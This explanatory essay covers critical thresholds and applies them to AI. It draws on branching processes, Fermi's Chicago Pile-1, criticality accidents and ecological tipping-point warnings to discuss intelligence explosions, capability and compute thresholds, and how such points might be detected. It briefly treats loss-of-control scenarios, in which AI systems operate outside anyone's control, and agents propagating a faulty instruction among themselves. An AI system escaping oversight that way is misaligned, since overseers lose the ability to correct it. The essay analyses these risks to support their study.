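# Critical thresholds in AI capability and scale: when a system becomes dangerous, and how the point could be identified

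## What a critical threshold is

A critical threshold is a value of some quantity at which a system starts to behave differently in kind. For example, an infection dies out if each patient passes it to slightly fewer than one other person on average, but a very similar infection can become an epidemic if each patient passes it to slightly more than one. Physicists, epidemiologists and ecologists have theories of critical thresholds for reactors, diseases and lakes, but there is no settled theory for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers want to know whether a similar threshold exists in the ability of AI systems, in the computing power behind them or in the number of copies that interact, and whether anyone could find it before crossing it.

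An AI *model* is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Most current models learned to do this from data through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second, a measure of speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses *agent* to mean an AI system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or doing things on the web. The same model can answer questions in a chat window and, with the right software, run as a thousand agents.

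### The multiplication factor

The simplest mathematical account of a threshold is the branching process. It starts with one event, which causes some number of new events, each of which causes its own, and so on. The number each event causes varies by chance, and its average is the multiplication factor, k. Francis Galton helped to found the subject in Victorian England, when he investigated why family names were dying out. In that problem, each father is an event, and the sons who carry on his name are the events that follow from it.

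One event leads on average to k events in the first round, k² in the second and kⁿ in the nth. If k is below 1, the process is subcritical. The rounds shrink on average, and the average total, S = 1 + k + k² + …, is finite. Multiplying S by k gives the same series without its first term, so kS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). The average total, including the first event, is 10 events at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the process is supercritical and the series has no finite sum. The 100th round averages about 2.7 events at k = 1.01 and about 13,800 at k = 1.1.

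So a rise in k from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the total ten times larger, and a further rise of 0.02, to 1.01, lets it grow without limit, even though the mechanism hasn't changed. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses uranium as an example. Adding a little more uranium moves the factor smoothly past 1, and the neutrons in the runaway reaction hit the atoms no harder than before.

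The change in outcome can take a long time to show. The table gives the average total number of events, the first one included.

| k | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 64 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | 2.1 million |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 152,000 | a number with 43 digits |

After ten rounds, an observer could hardly tell a k of 0.99 from a k of 1.01, though only the first process will eventually stop. The 43-digit entry assumes a constant k, which no real process keeps for long, because it runs out of whatever sustains it, such as uranium or people to infect. k also doesn't determine how fast a process grows in clock time. At 1.1, the size of a round doubles about every seven rounds, which takes seven minutes if a round lasts a minute and seven years if it lasts a year.

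Chance makes the observer's task harder. If the number of new events that each event causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent accidents, the total number of events in a chain at k = 0.9 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. At k = 0.99, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is nearly 1,000. Most chains stop after a few events, but a rare one runs for thousands. Supercritical chains can also die out early. For example, if an event causes no new event with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.3, then k = 1.2. A chain dies out if its first event causes nothing, or if every line that the first event starts dies out. The probability d that a chain dies out therefore satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.6d + 0.3d², and the solution that applies is one third. More than half of the chains that die out do so within three rounds, so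 a single chain that stops early is poor evidence that a process is subcritical.

A gradual cause can also have an abrupt effect without feedback. A machine with nine good parts and one bad one may do nothing until someone improves the bad one. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* suggests that human intelligence may have arisen like this. Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees and broadly similar in layout, and they grew by small steps, but only humans have travelled to the moon. This is weak evidence about AI because it is one case, nobody knows which change made the difference, and language and accumulated culture, some of which AI models had from the beginning, may account for much of the gap. The supplement acknowledges most of this, and concludes that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie or how near they are.

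### From the atomic pile to the intelligence explosion

Alan Turing applied the idea of criticality to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine has an effect that dies away, like the disturbance from a neutron entering an atomic pile (an early reactor) of less than critical size. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. To Turing, most human minds seemed subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" seemed supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

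Turing's chain reaction has the same multiplication factor, with ideas in place of events. He did not explain how to count ideas. He also did not claim to have shown anything, and called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". The chain reaction took place inside a single mind and did not involve machines building other machines.

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, supplied that step. He spoke of an "explosion" of machine design in a 1959 lecture at IBM, and developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine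 could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted at organism.earth). He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute the mechanism he described.

Good's premises yield one better machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the loop that Good left implicit, in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Suppose that each round of design yields an improvement nine tenths as large as the one before. By the formula above, the total improvement levels off at ten times the first. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop, includes gains that quickly fizzle out like this. Yudkowsky's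 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* likewise recasts Good's paragraph as a question about how fast intelligence grows when it is reinvested in making more intelligence. Whether the returns are large enough for an explosion is an empirical question, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" is now in the newspapers. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported in September that AI pioneers and executives were warning of one, while Naam (2026) put the sceptic's side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls recursive self-improvement speculative and fairly asks what the "self" in it is. Burtsev (2026) offers a reasonable answer in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treating the thing that improves as a whole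 research system, with its models, laboratories, computers and human researchers. On this reading, a loop can exist without any machine rewriting itself alone, and people may be part of the loop when it becomes supercritical.

### Three meanings of "dangerous threshold"

People who warn of a dangerous threshold in AI may mean any of three things, and what would count as evidence depends on which one they mean.

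A *runaway threshold* is the point at which a process begins to sustain and amplify itself. The leading candidate is the AI research loop, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. Burtsev places the threshold where each improvement helps research just enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. In his model, this point is not tied to a particular level of ability. Fast progress does not prove that a lab has crossed the threshold, since more money and computers can speed up a loop that is still below it. A loop that has just crossed it may also look like ordinary acceleration for some time.

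A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a system could cause or enable a stated serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places it where access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. A version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives the example of a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. One model and one user are enough to cross such a threshold, without anything having to multiply.

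An *action threshold* is a line that people choose in advance, at which they must test, protect, pause or report. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two legal examples. Under the European Union's AI Act, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, count as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. A United States executive order, since revoked, required reports at 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither number marks a known change in how models behave. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international agreements, found four that would ban training outright above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The limits could differ partly because drafters don't know where the danger starts, but drafters also consider the drawbacks of a low limit. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations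 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a limit set below the most advanced models is the most cautious but may also burden developers for no benefit.

Companies blur the last two meanings. In the policy just mentioned, Anthropic defined a "Capability Threshold" as a prespecified level of ability that signals both a meaningful increase in risk and a need for stronger safeguards, so the term is both a claim about danger and a promise to act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that such thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk, which properly means the likelihood and severity of harm. A company then has trouble justifying any particular safeguard, because it has not tied the safeguard to a concrete accident.

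Each of the three thresholds can be crossed without the others. A weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would pass the European threshold without putting anyone in greater danger. Better data or a better design can raise a model's ability with no increase in training compute, so a model well under the legal limit could become useful to a poisoner. That model might be no help in AI research, in which case it would not start a runaway. A research loop could also become supercritical while its models were still unable to cause any of the harms on a company's list and no regulator had set a threshold that applied to it. This last case is hypothetical, but Burtsev's model does not rule it out.

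### Crossing back

Some thresholds can be crossed in both directions. A vaccination campaign that brings k below 1 ends an epidemic. In Burtsev's model, the research loop can fall back below its threshold without any intervention. As one approach to building AI nears its limits, progress gets harder, and the loop begins to damp improvements instead of amplifying them. A scientific advance may then start it up again. Capability thresholds can also move. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects developers to revise them as society adapts. A model that can break into most banks this year may be harmless once the banks have repaired their software. Governments can also repeal action thresholds quickly.

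A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a system moves to another state and stays there even if the cause returns to its earlier level. A shallow lake turned murky by fertiliser runoff can stay murky after farmers cut the runoff to its former level, and clear only when they cut it much further. The closest equivalent in the AI literature is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The irreversibility here is part of the scenario's definition, not a finding about any existing system.

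Crossing back over a reversible threshold also does not undo what happened in the meantime. Suppose a process runs at k = 1.1 for 100 rounds before someone lowers k to 0.9. By then it has produced about 152,000 events, of which some 13,800 are still active. Each active event will lead to nine more, so another 124,000 events follow after the process has become subcritical. Some consequences last even longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. A developer who regrets publishing one can take down the page but cannot recall the copies.

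### What "scale" means

Discussions of the scale of AI conflate three quantities. The first is training compute, the computation a developer uses before a model is deployed. The second is the number of copies running after deployment, which is limited by the chips available and by how much people will pay to run them. The third is how connected the copies are, which includes which ones exchange messages or work on one another's output, and how many people they deal with.

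Laws and treaty proposals favour training compute because it is comparatively easy to count. But it is a rough guide even to ability, since developers can also improve a system's performance by giving it more computation when it runs after training. It also doesn't measure how many copies are running or whom they reach.

Ability and numbers may have to be judged together. Suppose that agents pass a faulty instruction to one another. Each agent that accepts it contacts 20 others in the next round, and each of those accepts it with a probability of 4 percent. Then k = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and one faulty instruction leads to an average of five acceptances in all, counting the first. If the agents become more persuasive and the probability rises to 6 percent, k rises to 1.2. It also rises to 1.2 if the probability stays at 4 percent but each agent contacts 30 others. A laboratory test on a single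 copy could measure its persuasiveness but not the number of contacts.

More copies move a system towards a runaway only to the extent that they add connections. A thousand sets of agents with no contact between them start a thousand separate chains of five acceptances each, and k remains 0.8. If the harm is serious enough, though, those 5,000 events may be bad enough without a runaway.

Connected groups can be supercritical together even when each is subcritical alone. Consider two groups of agents in which each event causes on average 0.6 new events in its own group and 0.5 in the other. Either group alone is subcritical, and a chain of events in it would average 2.5 events in total. Together they have a factor of 1.1. Burtsev derives the corresponding result for research organisations that learn from one another's advances, where every laboratory may be subcritical by its own records even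 though the field as a whole is not. Links can also pass through people. If an agent persuades its user to start another agent, counting only messages between machines will underestimate k.

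## How nuclear engineers approach the critical point

Nuclear engineers can work out in advance where a critical threshold lies, approach it in small steps and stop on either side of it. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues first did this in the autumn of 1942, when they built Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court under a University of Chicago stadium. This is the clearest case of people finding a dangerous threshold by controlled experiment.

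When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission releases energy and, on the figure Fermi used, an average of 2.2 new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, and graphite or impurities absorb others. Here k is the average number per fission that split another nucleus. Neutrons escape through the surface, so a larger pile loses a smaller share of them and has a higher k.

### Chicago Pile-1

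Before finishing the pile, the Chicago group built thirty smaller ones, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). None of these could sustain a reaction, but measurements on such piles gave the value that k would have in an infinitely large pile, from which no neutron could escape. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports values of 1.067 for lumps of uranium metal set in graphite and 1.039 for uranium oxide. Both are above 1, so a large enough pile had to become critical, but the group didn't know exactly how large it needed to be.

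To build the first nuclear reactor, Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite bricks in layers about four inches thick, with lumps of uranium in alternate layers. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They needed no special source of neutrons, because a few uranium nuclei were always splitting by themselves.

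Below the threshold, a pile amplifies these few neutrons. *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals* (Groh, 2004) gives the amplification as 1/(1 − k), which is also the formula for the average total of a subcritical chain. The neutron count therefore rises steeply as k nears 1, and it is hard to tell from the curve where the count will become infinite. The inverse of the count is easier to read because it is proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero at the threshold.

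Suppose a detector would register 100 neutrons a minute from the source alone. It registers 500 at k = 0.80, 667 at 0.85 and 1,000 at 0.90. The inverses of these counts are 0.0020, 0.0015 and 0.0010. If each step added the same amount of uranium, two more steps would bring the inverse to zero. An engineer can work this out from the counts without knowing k.

Fermi had to correct for the size of the pile. If k for an infinitely large pile of his materials had been exactly 1, the count at the centre would have grown as the square of the pile's radius. He therefore divided the squared radius by the count. As the pile grows, this ratio stays constant if the pile can never become critical and falls to zero if it can. The first three columns of the table come from his measurements. The last column is a straight-line forecast from each row and the one above it.

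| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Squared radius ÷ count | Forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Between layers 45 and 51, for example, the corrected inverse fell from 70 to 25, or by 7.5 a layer. At that rate it would reach zero after another 3.3 layers. Fermi drew a curve through all his points and put the critical layer at about the 56th. The earliest forecast in the table is off by more than eight layers, but it errs on the safe side by placing the threshold too early, because the points lie on a curve that flattens. If the curve steepened instead, a straight line would make the more dangerous mistake of placing the threshold too late.

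Calculation alone would have misled the group about the size at which the pile would become critical. The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history known as the Smyth Report, records that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates, which were meant to avoid building too small a pile. The group had put up a tent of balloon cloth so that they could pump out the neutron-absorbing air if the pile failed to become critical. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had led them to underestimate k by 0.003 or 0.004.

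Well before they laid the 56th layer, the builders began keeping strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, in slots in the pile. They took the strips out once a day to take measurements. Any one strip could hold the pile below the threshold, so they could add a 57th layer without starting a reaction.

On 2 December, George Weil pulled out the last cadmium rod a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as it does at any k below 1, and Fermi predicted where it would settle. In mid-afternoon the count kept climbing instead of levelling off. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the reaction rate doubled roughly every minute. The group let the power reach half a watt, then shut the pile down. For safety they had an automatic rod, a weighted emergency rod and three men standing above the pile with a cadmium solution. The automatic rod had dropped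 in once, just before lunch, because someone had set its trip point too low.

Fermi found that his pile responded slowly near the critical point. With the control rod a centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time (roughly how long the intensity takes to respond) was about four hours. An experimenter who reads the counter too soon after a change therefore gets too low a count and overestimates the distance to the threshold.

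### Delayed neutrons

A chain reaction that doubles every minute gives people time to act. It grows this slowly only because a few neutrons are released late. Fission releases most neutrons at once, and engineers call these prompt neutrons. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from some of the fragments of the split nucleus as they decay. In uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors burn, delayed neutrons make up 0.65 percent of the total and come from fragments with half-lives between 0.23 and 55.6 seconds, according to *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels*, part of a U.S. Department of Energy handbook.

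*Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary*, from the same handbook, gives about 0.00005 seconds for one round of prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for one round of delayed ones. With prompt neutrons alone, a reactor would go through 20,000 rounds a second, and at k = 1.001 its power would increase by a factor of about 480 million each second. If 0.65 percent of the neutrons are delayed, the average round lasts about 0.08 seconds. The reactor then goes through about 12 rounds a second, and at the same k its power grows by roughly 1 percent each second.

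The average is a fair guide only while the chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons have a multiplication factor of 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.9945. They would die out on their own, so the reaction has to wait for the delayed neutrons. At a k of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons reach a factor of 1 and can sustain the reaction alone. This second threshold is called *prompt criticality*. The controllable band between the two thresholds is only 0.0065 wide in uranium-235 and about 0.002 wide in plutonium-239.

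Growth speeds up as k rises across the band. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, k rises suddenly to 0.001 above the threshold in a reactor with a delayed fraction of 0.006. The power jumps by a fifth and then climbs steadily. If the excess is closer to the delayed fraction, the climb is very fast. Chicago Pile-1, with k at 1.0006, was less than a tenth of the way across the band. The error in the earlier estimates of k was about half the width of the band, so Fermi's group could not have relied on those estimates to stay inside it.

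No operator can react in time once a reactor passes prompt criticality. Training material from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives an example in which power grows by a factor of 2 × 10⁸⁶ in one second, and describes this as "difficult to control". No reactor could get that far, because the heat expands the fuel or boils the water around it, which lowers k. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes a simple model in which each unit of energy released lowers k by a fixed amount, b. If k starts at e above prompt criticality, it falls back to prompt criticality after the reactor has released e/b of energy. Power peaks at that point, and the reactor releases about as much energy again while power falls, for a total of about 2e/b.

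The model doesn't predict what the energy will do to the reactor. In 1954, a team in Idaho deliberately pushed the BORAX reactor past prompt criticality, expecting it to release about 80 megajoules. It released 135, and the steam explosion threw a one-tonne control mechanism some 30 feet into the air. In a 1962 test on a small reactor core called Spert, also in Idaho, the nuclear burst was very close to the prediction, but about 15 milliseconds after it ended, a steam explosion that nobody had predicted destroyed the core. There had been no sign of such an explosion in milder tests.

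### Accidents and margins

McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 60 accidents in which a chain reaction ran out of control. Thirty-eight of them, which killed 12 people, happened in experiments and research reactors where people meant to approach the threshold. The other 22, which killed nine, happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium and were supposed to stay well below it. The review excludes large power reactors, so it doesn't cover Chernobyl.

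All 22 plant accidents had several causes, and human action was the dominant one in each. None came from a specialist's faulty calculation. At the Mayak plant in the Soviet Union in 1953, the rules allowed 500 grams of plutonium per vessel, but the shift's plan would have put about 620 grams into a vessel listed in the log as empty. The vessel ended up with 842 grams, including 224 that were not logged as being in that vessel. Existing physics explained all 22 accidents, so a good theory of k was not enough to prevent them.

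Experimenters have also misapplied the stepwise method that worked in Chicago. At Hanford, in Washington State, a crew in 1951 withdrew a cadmium rod from a plutonium solution in steps but didn't wait long enough between them. At Vinca in Yugoslavia in 1958, a team raised the level of heavy water in a reactor and watched for the count to level off. Two detectors leveled off only because they had reached their maximum reading. A third gave erratic readings, and the team disconnected it. The power kept rising until a team member smelled ozone. One of the six people present died.

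In February 1971, a supervisor at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow assumed that replacing an iron reflector with a beryllium one would have as small an effect in a new arrangement of fuel as it had in an earlier one. The change had raised k by less than 1 percent in the earlier arrangement, but it raised k by about 10 percent in the new one. He then pumped water into the core without a full crew or a neutron source, and without plotting the inverse count after each step. About fifty bursts followed. Radiation and steam kept the staff from the control desk, and the pump ran for another five to seven minutes, until someone cut the electricity at a substation.

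Processing plants mostly avoid such mistakes by staying well below the threshold. They limit the amount of material in a vessel, add neutron absorbers or use narrow vessels from which many neutrons escape. Shape can matter as much as quantity. At Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, workers poured 45 litres of uranium solution into a wide vessel and started a chain reaction that killed two of them. The same solution would have been far below the threshold in the storage tanks meant for it. Managers and regulators had not thought such an accident credible.

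Plant accidents became rarer as these precautions spread. The United States and the Soviet Union each had about one a year around 1960; from the late 1960s there was about one a decade. McLaughlin and colleagues credit safer vessels, written standards and more attention from managers. The last reported accident anywhere was in 1999, according to the NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a paper on the American Nuclear Society's website.

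A reactor has to be able to start up, so engineers cannot keep it permanently far below the threshold. Instead, they give it a shutdown margin, which is how far k is below 1 when the control rods are in. The margin has to be larger than the rise in k from any single change someone could make by mistake. In the SL-1 reactor in Idaho, it was about 3 percent, some four times the width of the controllable band. The best evidence is that in January 1961 a man reassembling the controls pulled the central rod out by hand, as fast as he could. That used up the whole margin and raised k past prompt criticality. Power peaked at about 20,000 megawatts in a reactor built for 3, and all three men on duty died.

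### Whether AI has a comparable threshold

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers its title question with "Probably". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks AIs can complete grows roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the effects of AI need not be gradual even if this growth is smooth, because k also rises smoothly through 1, and the chain reaction changes from dying out to growing when it does. They suggest the AI research loop as a possible mechanism, since feedback loops are a common cause of threshold effects.

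Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a smooth trend in ability doesn't guarantee smooth consequences. But the reactor isn't evidence that AI has a multiplication factor or that the factor is close to 1, and many smooth trends never cross a threshold. Their main argument doesn't depend on a threshold, because they think AI that surpasses people would be deadly whether it arrived quickly or slowly. They see the possibility of a threshold as a reason to act early.

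Yudkowsky and Soares also quote a saying that people can react to exponential change only too early or too late. This is true of people who wait until the growth is obvious or who have nothing to measure beforehand, but Fermi's group knew roughly how many layers they had left and inserted the cadmium before the pile could run away. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have nothing to measure beforehand and are "flying blind".

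In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2015) objects to a looser version of the comparison. Someone who remembers only that AI is supposed to resemble nuclear weapons may expect AI to advance as suddenly as explosives did. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as effective. Grace attributes this jump to a change of energy source, from chemical to nuclear reactions, with nothing of intermediate strength between them. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

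The need for a critical mass doesn't explain the leap in explosive power either. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear explosion. Grace calculates that even if the power of bombs had grown gradually over that time, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

Her argument does not refute the comparison with a single pile, and she allows that the comparison may be important. But it does show that crossing a threshold does not determine the size of what follows. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, but they release far less energy than nuclear ones. Even a proof that AI research had become self-sustaining would not show how far it would go.

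AI progress is also harder to predict than a chain reaction in uranium, because each improvement changes the system that looks for the next one. In uranium, one fission is much like the next, and in most of the excursions McLaughlin and colleagues describe, the energy released lowers k. In AI research, the growing difficulty of further progress may lower k, while the system's growing capability may raise it.

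### What the Chicago method requires

Fermi's group had a theory of k (the neutron multiplication factor), a signal they could measure below the threshold, small steps they could reverse, and a way to shut the pile down. AI researchers have some of these for some kinds of threshold.

A theory of k exists for cases where agents pass something on, such as the faulty instruction in the earlier example. Burtsev and others have also written down a factor for the AI research loop, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The Chicago estimates were wrong too, so a rough theory might be enough if it identifies a quantity that must reach zero at the threshold. Capability thresholds have no such quantity, since no known test score has to reach zero when a model becomes able to help someone make a weapon.

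The threshold for a group of agents can also be estimated before the group reaches it. Suppose again that each agent accepts a faulty instruction with a probability of 4 percent. An experimenter introduces one instruction into an isolated group and counts the acceptances, including the first. The average total is 1.67 with 10 contacts per agent, 2.5 with 15 and 5 with 20. The inverses of these averages are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a line through them reaches zero at the threshold of 25 contacts. Chance affects these counts more than those from a pile, which has a huge number of neutrons. At 20 contacts the standard deviation of the total is about 10, so reducing the standard error of the average to 0.5 takes about 400 trials. The forecast also fails if agents become more likely to accept the instruction as their contacts increase, much as the reflector's effect changed with the arrangement at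 Kurchatov.

The research loop has no comparable signal yet. The loop's source is human work and money, which have been growing, so faster progress could come from a stronger source or a higher k. Fermi could correct for the growth of his source because he knew how it depended on the size of the pile. Nobody can remove the human researchers from a company to see whether its progress dies away. AI tests also have maximum scores, so if the strongest systems all score close to full marks, their results level off like the readings at Vinca, even if their ability is still improving.

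AI developers have often scaled up in large steps. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, a more than hundredfold increase. By contrast, the last layer of the Chicago pile added less than 2 percent to the number of layers. Developers can take smaller steps, for instance by testing a model at intervals during training or by adding agents a few at a time. A safety margin below a dangerous ability needs to be wider than the largest jump in ability that the next step could bring.

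At Chicago, everyone who could add to the pile was in the same group, and a single strip of cadmium was enough to stop the reaction. A company can likewise shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, if it notices the problem in time and the controls still work. But nobody can recall published weights, and one company shutting down its own systems would not stop a research loop that ran through several companies. The delay before an improvement in AI leads to faster research might give people some time to react, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor.

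## Warning signs before tipping points in ecosystems and climate

Fermi's group could add a layer to the pile, take a measurement and stop, but an experiment that found an ocean current's tipping point might also destroy the current. Ecologists and climate scientists therefore look for early-warning signals, which are changes in a system's ordinary fluctuations that should appear before the tipping point. The best-known signals come from *critical slowing down*, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small shocks.

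### Why recovery slows down

Fertiliser can turn a clear shallow lake murky. If wind stirs up some mud while the lake is still clear, the water soon clears again. But if the water becomes too cloudy, the plants that keep it clear die for lack of light. At a given level of fertiliser, the lake therefore has a stable level of cloudiness, to which it returns after small shocks, and a higher level beyond which it turns murky. More fertiliser brings these two levels closer together, and at the tipping point they meet and disappear. Mathematicians call this a fold or saddle-node bifurcation.

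The pull back towards the clear state is zero at both the stable level and the boundary. When the two are close together, the pull has little room to grow between them, so it stays weak and recovery is slow. In the simplest equation for a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. The rate falls to half its original value when a quarter of the original distance is left, and to a tenth when 1 percent is left.

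Slower recovery makes each observation more like the one before, which raises the autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with itself one step earlier). New shocks also arrive before the old ones have faded, so deviations accumulate and the variance rises.

A first-order autoregressive model describes both effects. In each step, the system keeps a fraction *a* of its deviation from the stable state and receives a new random shock with variance *s*². *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives the autocorrelation in this model, which equals *a* and approaches 1 at the tipping point. Each step multiplies the variance of the deviation by *a*² and adds *s*² from the new shock. A steady variance *V* therefore satisfies *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives *V* = *s*²/(1 − *a*²). The table takes *s*² as 1.

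| a | Steps for a shock to fade by half | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.26 | 3.20 |

The formula is the same geometric sum that gives the size of a subcritical chain, with a² in place of k. The inverse of the variance therefore falls to zero at the tipping point, much as the inverse of Fermi's neutron count did at criticality.

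Variance and autocorrelation are harder to measure than a neutron count. When the autocorrelation is near 0.9, an estimate from 100 observations has a standard error of about 0.045, almost as large as the gap between 0.9 and 0.95. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) averages 10,000 simulated runs and finds a visible rise in autocorrelation before the transition. In a single run, which is all we can observe in nature, the autocorrelation fluctuates so much that the rise is hard to make out.

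### Yeast and a lake

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested the theory on laboratory populations of yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls and share the products with their neighbours, so a sparse population grows slowly. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each population, for example one part in 750, into fresh sucrose and discarded the rest. They repeated this at eight dilution factors. At factors from 500 to 1,600, populations that started below a critical density died out, and denser ones settled at a stable level. At higher factors, every population collapsed.

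After locating the tipping point, the team kept at least 46 populations at each of several dilution factors and followed their fluctuations for five days. The standard deviation began to rise at a factor of about 1,000 and eventually more than doubled. Above 1,200, the autocorrelation time (roughly how long a deviation lasts) rose from less than two days to more than a week. By the formula above, that change alone would raise the standard deviation by at least 60 percent, so the two results are consistent. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, didn't change systematically, although other researchers had proposed it as a warning signal.

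This is strong evidence that critical slowing down occurs in living populations. But Dai and colleagues had dozens of copies of the system, held conditions constant while they measured, and had already killed other populations to find the threshold.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried something similar outdoors, in two lakes in northern Wisconsin called Peter and Paul. Peter Lake covers six acres, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*. Small fish that eat zooplankton dominated it. Large predatory bass dominated Paul Lake, which the team left alone for comparison. Peter Lake started with 39 adult bass, and the team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were nearly 1,300 young ones. The small fish dwindled, and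 by mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of them.

Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. During much of 2009 and the first half of 2010, its variance was far higher in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake, and its daily autocorrelation stayed near 1 for weeks at a time. These signals appeared more than a year before the change in the food web was complete. Paul Lake had the same weather but didn't show this pattern, so the bass probably caused it.

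A warning that comes before a change is complete may still come too late to stop it. The food web in Peter Lake was already reorganising when the signals appeared, and nobody had mapped its tipping point as Dai and colleagues did for yeast. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether acting on the warning could have reversed the change. They also manipulated only one lake, and chose a slow change and frequent sampling to give the method its best chance. Such conditions are uncommon elsewhere. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, describes field data of the necessary length and quality as rare, and cites a large analysis of field studies that seldom detected threshold responses.

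### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Salt helps the water sink, so the current partly sustains itself by bringing salt north, and enough fresh water from rain and melting ice might shut it down. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found warning signs up to 250 years before a collapse in a climate model, but detecting them required about 550 years of monitoring. Instruments have measured the real current continuously only since 2004.

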